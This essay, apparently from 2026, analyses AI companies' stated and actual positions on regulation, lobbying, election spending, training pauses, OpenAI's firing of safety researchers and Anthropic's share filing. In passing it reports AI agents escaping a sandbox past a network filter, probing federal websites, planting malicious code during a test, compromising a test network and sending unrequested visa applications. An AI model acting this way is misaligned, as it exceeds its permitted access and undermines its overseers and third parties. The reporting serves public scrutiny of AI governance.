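Company leaders often call for "shared standards", which can mean a statute, a treaty or a promise among competitors. In practice, these differ in who writes the standard, who checks that companies meet it and what happens to a company that doesn't. Amodei proposes that a legislature and an agency write the rules, that government testers and embedded evaluators check compliance, and that the government be able to stop the model. OpenAI's statement of November 30 would have developers agree on the limits, but it doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that didn't comply. The White House accord provides for outside auditors, but the companies choose them and face no penalty for noncompliance.

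A voluntary standard can be a step towards law. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers finished its first code for steam boilers in 1914, after a series of deadly explosions, and states then made it compulsory. Engineers knew more about boilers than legislators did, and their code gave the states definite requirements to adopt, such as the thickness of steel plates. OpenAI's statement has no number in it to enforce, so a state could not adopt it yet. If OpenAI's thresholds developed as the boiler code did, publishing them before there was an enforcer would still be sensible.

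In September 2026, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt common standards for frontier AI, Constantin reports. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told the Council in July 2023 that governments could not leave the development of AI solely to private companies.

The Security Council is one of the few international bodies that can impose obligations on every country. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, and it could in principle do something similar for AI. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so in practice the Council could impose only rules that both accept. The speech did not bind anyone, including the speaker's company, but it was a clearer appeal to governments than the statement OpenAI published two months later.

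The table compares the most definite position each company has taken. "Voluntary" under audits means the company signed the White House accord, and a dash means it has no clear position on record.

| | Disclosure | Outside audits | Power to block models | Limits on pace | Overriding state laws | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants it in law | Wants them in law | For, including training | Wants them in law | Against, in most areas | Against a pause, but would prevent full recursive self-improvement |
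| OpenAI | Signed the EU code | Voluntary | For licences in 2023, against prior approval in 2025 | For shared limits, with no enforcer | For, in 2025 | Would forgo superintelligence rather than lose control, but asks for no ban |
| Google | Signed the EU code | Voluntary | Preferred existing regulators in 2023 | Hassabis welcomed them | For, in 2025 | Hassabis open to a pause if everyone joined |
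| Microsoft | Signed the EU code | – | For licences in 2023 | Nadella welcomed them | For, through lobbyists, in 2025 | – |
| Meta | Refused the EU code | Voluntary | – | – | For, through lobbyists, in 2025 | – |
| SpaceXAI | Signed the EU code's safety chapter | Voluntary | Musk backed SB 1047 in 2024 | Musk welcomed them | – | Musk signed the 2023 pause letter |
| Nvidia | – | Voluntary | – | Huang against | For | – |
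| Andreessen Horowitz | For a federal standard | – | Against licensing | Against | For | Against |

Most of the companies accept outside audits, which leave the final decision to the company. Only Anthropic currently asks for a law that would let the government stop a training run. Nobody in the table supports the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders has proposed. Several leaders welcomed pacing in September, but that doesn't show how they would respond to an agency with the power to impose it.

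### Why the positions changed

The main public dispute in 2025 was about whether states could require companies to publish safety plans. By the end of 2026, Anthropic was asking for limits on how AI may be used to build AI, and OpenAI was asking for limits on how intelligent AI may become. The change began among employees and then reached their bosses. The employees' July open letter, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), asked for the ability to slow down, a milder request than an immediate slowdown. Amodei went further in a September essay that linked to the letter.

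Both companies now say that the danger has become concrete. Amodei's evidence came in stages, first Mythos Preview's hacking ability, then the faster pace of research and the attack on Hugging Face. Altman and Brockman cite their agent's escape from its sandbox and the prospect of systems that people cannot monitor. Outsiders can check the incidents fairly well because victims and investigators have described them, but Anthropic's redactions make the acceleration in research much harder to check.

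Competition with China is less of an explanation, because the companies do not claim it has eased. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Amodei still regards an authoritarian victory as a disaster. In 2025 Altman treated the rivalry as a reason to keep the government out of decisions about releases. Amodei now uses it as a reason for the government to restrict chip exports, so that American companies can slow down.

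## What AI companies have done, and how to explain it

On May 16, 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI. Eight days later, in London, he said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which legislators were still drafting. He took the remark back within two days.

OpenAI had been lobbying on the Act since 2022. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had sent EU officials a paper the previous September, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google also wanted the heavier duties to fall on whoever used a model for something risky. There is a reasonable case for this, because the same model can sort job applications and write poems. But Altman's licensing proposal was based on the idea that some models need control before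 anyone has put them to a particular use.

In late 2023 the opposition came from smaller companies. Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models, and the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead. The final EU AI Act kept binding rules.

### From SB 1047 to preemption

California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, report incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

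OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in August 2024 that the federal government should make such rules, and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Anthropic asked the state to focus on penalties after a catastrophe instead of enforcing standards beforehand, and to drop a proposed new agency. Wiener accepted much of this, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models even though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

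Anthropic's 2024 request looks awkward now that the company wants the government to be able to stop a training run before any harm occurs. Amodei can correctly answer that the models have changed. OpenAI's argument that rules should be federal is less convincing because Altman told the Senate nine months later that federal approval before release would be disastrous.

The companies opposed the disclosure laws that followed less strongly. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and asked him to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that promoted SB 53, said that during the negotiations OpenAI had subpoenaed private messages about the bill. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was behind Encode.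 In New York, Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised an early version of the RAISE Act as too broad, and both companies expressed support after Governor Hochul negotiated the weaker version.

Meanwhile, much of the industry was trying to get state laws overridden. The Senate removed the ten-year moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and an attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill failed that December. The campaign then moved to the elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes political groups backed by OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

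### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with $100 million to defeat candidates who favour stricter regulation. The network's backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. The network copied a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 on punishing opponents and helping allies in both parties.

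A rival network, Public First, started months later and says it supports tighter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given at least $20 million to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections. This condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can cover the nonprofit's other costs and free up other donations for elections.

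*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyses the networks' filings with the Federal Election Commission. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's later figures. The table shows the position in late October.

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Both networks, on primaries | 50.7 |
| Part of that spent for or against Alex Bores | 21.3 |
| Leading the Future, on the general election | 7.4 |
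| Leading the Future, cash still on hand | 34 |
| Leading the Future, routed through new Delaware companies | over 30 |

Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York and lost. Executives from rival AI companies funded opposite sides of the race, which accounted for 42% of the primary money. A watchdog group alleges that the payments through Delaware companies broke disclosure rules.

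More money was going into politics than the networks had spent. By September a small group of AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Meta had separate groups for state races, and the New York Times reported in February that it planned to spend $65 million on them. These sums are small for the donors, since OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $180 million in about sixteen hours at their July rate.

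The networks mostly stayed out of the general election. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races. A researcher at Public Citizen, a group that tracks campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres. That may be right, but spending on safe candidates also earns the gratitude of people who are almost certain to be in Congress.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans lost both chambers in November, so many of these candidates would probably have lost whether or not the industry backed them.

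### Pauses and delays

The companies have also slowed themselves down. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. ChatGPT came out in the meantime and took most of the market. Companies have announced several more delays since the attack on Hugging Face.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What had happened |
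|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some training of its newest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking |
| About September 1 | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, including Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code during a British test |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its newest models | An agent escaped its sandbox |
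| September 28 | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's researchers had raised security concerns |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

In August OpenAI also shifted resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It continued smaller training runs. In the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. Monitoring like this continues to use computing after a pause ends, which makes it better evidence of commitment than a two-week delay. The article also reports a common suspicion online that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that went badly.

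The sandbox escape in September was minor. An agent that was supposed to look up information got around a network filter and contacted a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, an alert came within 15 minutes and a human responded about three minutes later. In July the company had taken days. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the training pause hours after disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on federal websites over the summer. Three days later, the company's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The White House meeting on AI safety was the next day, and GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale about seven weeks later.

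Anthropic's delay in November covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic also held back new frontier models from general release until its misuse filters improved, and limited its own staff's use of one model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose leaders are a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay could halve it.

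The real loss is probably smaller. In a footnote, Amodei says that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't tell, but an embedded evaluator who could see the company's computing schedule from before the decision could settle the question in an afternoon.

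The promise to wait 14 days before a new model may work on its successors has drawn more scorn. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise lame and supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a decisive level of capability. Six such waits would total 84 days.

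Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing. Each company chose when to pause, what to exempt and when to resume, without needing outside approval.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

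The companies have also given outsiders access. Besides METR and Apollo, OpenAI admitted Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. How much these outsiders learn depends largely on whether employees feel free to talk to them.

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was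 the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may reasonably enforce rules about what staff share with outsiders, including invited ones, and OpenAI had real secrets to protect. But if a researcher can lose a job over how they talked to an evaluator, others will say less, whatever the company intended. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't help much, because it protects employees who report dangers to public authorities or to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. A law that required embedded evaluators would therefore also need to protect the people who speak to them.

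### What Anthropic tells investors

In August 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic expected to tell investors it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue. Karpf compares this with the call for a slowdown and concludes that Amodei's worry is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

The $30 trillion is a "total addressable market", meaning what sellers would take in if every possible customer bought, not a forecast. It is close to the annual output of the US economy, which makes sense only if AI could do a large share of the work that people are now paid for. Anthropic therefore tells investors and legislators much the same thing about the size of AI's effects.

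Before selling shares, a company files a Form S-1 that describes its business and its risks. In its filing, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that Anthropic mentions such risks only briefly and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors. An S-1 exists to inform investors, so this complaint is an argument for requiring a second document for the public.

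Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that rivals will win if Anthropic does not achieve it. A month later Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on the same process. The two positions are compatible if a company that slows down alone will lose to its rivals. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic takes that view of pacing in the filing, though it will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not. In November the company's amended S-1 added that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

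A plan in an S-1 deserves more weight than one in an essay, because investors can sue over a misleading filing. The risk warnings in an S-1 deserve less weight, because lawyers include every danger they can think of so that no shareholder can later complain that they weren't told.

If Anthropic wanted to stop, outside shareholders could not easily prevent it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, a trust chooses most of the board, and the company is legally committed to balancing profit against a public purpose. Money is a tighter constraint. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic could afford to stop for six weeks, but several years without better models to sell might ruin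 it.

### Alarmed but unable to stop alone

One explanation for this record is that the companies' leaders are frightened but believe stopping alone would only give the lead to somebody worse. If so, they would ask for rules that bind everyone, accept delays that don't lose them the race, and sound worried in private as well as in public.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that some staff want to stop training new models altogether. These warnings are probably not marketing, since few people would promote a product by telling a reporter that it should never go on sale.

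Another comment beneath StanislavKrym's post illustrates the reasoning with numbers. If Anthropic thinks that things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in front and a 60% chance with anyone else, it would expect stopping alone to lower that chance by 20 percentage points. OpenAI's leaders may believe the same about their own company, in which case both companies race to protect the world from each other. But if slowing down together would raise the chance to 90% whoever came first, each company should prefer a binding law even to its own victory. One would expect leaders who believe something like this to ask for a law, though the belief that one's own company is the safe one is suspiciously convenient.

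OpenAI's record fits less well. The company opposed SB 1047, and Altman argued in 2025 against the kind of approval he had proposed in 2023. Its president, Greg Brockman, signed November's call for limits on superintelligence after more than a year as one of the main donors to a network that campaigns against stricter regulation. He may have changed his mind, and the events of 2026 gave him good reason to, but this would be easier to believe if he asked the network to stop opposing candidates who want such limits.

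Critics of the employees' July letter objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) recounts. The objection is partly right, because the delays of 2026 show that a leading company can slow down for some weeks and survive, but a company that stopped completely would soon be overtaken. Being unable to stop is therefore a poor excuse for not taking less disruptive precautions, such as watching every test of a dangerous agent in real time.

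### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few firms each stand to gain a lot from a favourable rule, while millions of customers each lose a little, so the firms put more effort into influencing it. Stigler argued that a barrier to new competitors is often among the things established firms most want from the state. He pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not let in any new major carriers since 1938.

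On November 30, Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, adding that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The arithmetic supports Sacks if the rules apply to everybody. Suppose that compliance costs every company $50 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | With an exemption below $500 million |
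|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 10% | 10% |
| $100 million | 50% | 0 |

Under the exemption, the burden is heaviest for a company that has just passed the threshold. Legislators could ease it by making duties grow with company size. For instance, if a levy of 0.1% of revenue covered the evaluators' costs, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000.

Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so the small custom models that Sacks worries about should not be covered. The drawback, VandeHei and Allen note, is that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter. The companies with the most to fear are probably well-funded challengers that are near the frontier but have little revenue yet.

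The capture explanation predicts that a company will ask for rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Some facts fit this prediction. Karpf observes that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. A limit on the pace of AI development might also keep the leading companies ahead.

But waiting periods and delays are expensive for large companies. If a new model would add 20% to a company's $50 billion annual revenue, a two-month delay costs about $1.7 billion, over thirty times the fixed cost in the table. Amodei has also turned down two favours that a company seeking protection would want: a broad override of state laws and weaker liability for companies that comply with federal rules.

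Stigler's theory explains the rest of the industry better. Capture can produce weak rules as well as burdensome ones, and every large developer would benefit greatly from a single light federal law that removed the stricter state laws. OpenAI and Google have asked for something like this, and Leading the Future has spent heavily to get it. Sacks's criticism applies at least as well to that campaign, whose aims are close to the administration's.

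### Danger as advertising

AI companies might also talk about danger to advertise how powerful their products are. A product that could end civilisation must be very capable, and investors may want to own part of it. If this explanation is right, we would expect a company's warnings to be loudest when it is raising money, to exaggerate what its models can do, and to do its business little harm.

The timing fits, since Anthropic and OpenAI both gave their most dramatic warnings while preparing to sell shares. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait. That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price had been below $83 the week before and had already climbed at least 10% before the news came out.

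Other facts count against the explanation. If fear sold shares, Anthropic would have put extinction near the front of its S-1. On Mowshowitz's reading it did the opposite, though fear of being sued over the filing may have restrained it. Outside tests have also confirmed some of the most alarming claims, such as those about hacking skills, which AISI measured. And some of the companies' disclosures were merely embarrassing and gave investors no reason to buy shares, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its model sent the State Department 20 visa applications.

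Advertising is probably a better explanation for the style of some warnings than for why companies give them at all. It also gives companies a reason to talk more readily about superintelligence, which sounds impressive, than about a misconfigured test.

### Lawsuits and public anger

Companies may instead be protecting themselves. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that analysts and former government evaluators think the two companies are seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. If so, we would expect them to adopt safety measures after accidents and bad publicity, and to welcome rules that limit what victims can claim.

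The evidence fits the first prediction well, especially for OpenAI, whose pauses followed incidents that had become public or were about to. The super PACs also withdrew from close races as opinion turned against AI. Four of the five delays in the table came after something had gone wrong or raised an alarm. The exception, by Amodei's account, was Anthropic's delay in November. But a company that was sincerely alarmed by what it learned from an accident would also pause afterwards, so the timing fits that explanation nearly as well.

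The second prediction fails for Anthropic, since Amodei wants liability left as it is. Any company worried about lawsuits would be unwise to publish essays about losing control of its models. To prove negligence, a victim normally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and California is already arguing that the Hugging Face attack was. A chief executive's public warnings about such accidents help plaintiffs prove this, so most defence lawyers would advise him to say nothing.

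### Motives and arguments

No single motive explains all of this. OpenAI's safety researchers, president and lawyers want different things, and the company's conduct depends partly on who won each argument. Anthropic's conduct since 2025 looks most like sincere alarm in a company that also wants to win. OpenAI's looks more like self-protection and a preference for light rules, with growing alarm since the summer. The conduct of Meta and Andreessen Horowitz needs no special explanation, because they have mostly said they want fewer rules and have spent money accordingly.

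Even if the most cynical account were true of every company, the argument for oversight would be no weaker. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its competitors opposed the law, and some called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, because limits on advertising would make it harder for other brands to catch up. They may well have been right about Philip Morris's motives, but the case for regulating cigarettes depended on medical evidence that they caused cancer, which Philip Morris had spent decades disputing.

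The case for overseeing AI likewise depends on whether its premises are true. Whether a company's losses stop at its assets doesn't depend on Amodei's sincerity, and OpenAI's models compromised AISI's test network regardless of what Altman hoped to gain from the publicity. Sincerity wouldn't make a false premise true either, since an executive can sincerely fear something that will never happen.

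A company's motives matter when a claim rests on its word. Anthropic's claim that its research is accelerating is one example, because a company selling shares has reasons to make its progress look fast. Motives also matter when legislators write the details of a law. A company that sincerely wants a law will still prefer a threshold that covers its rivals, an evaluator it already knows and a standard it already meets. Congress can accept Amodei's argument for a law and have someone else draft those provisions.
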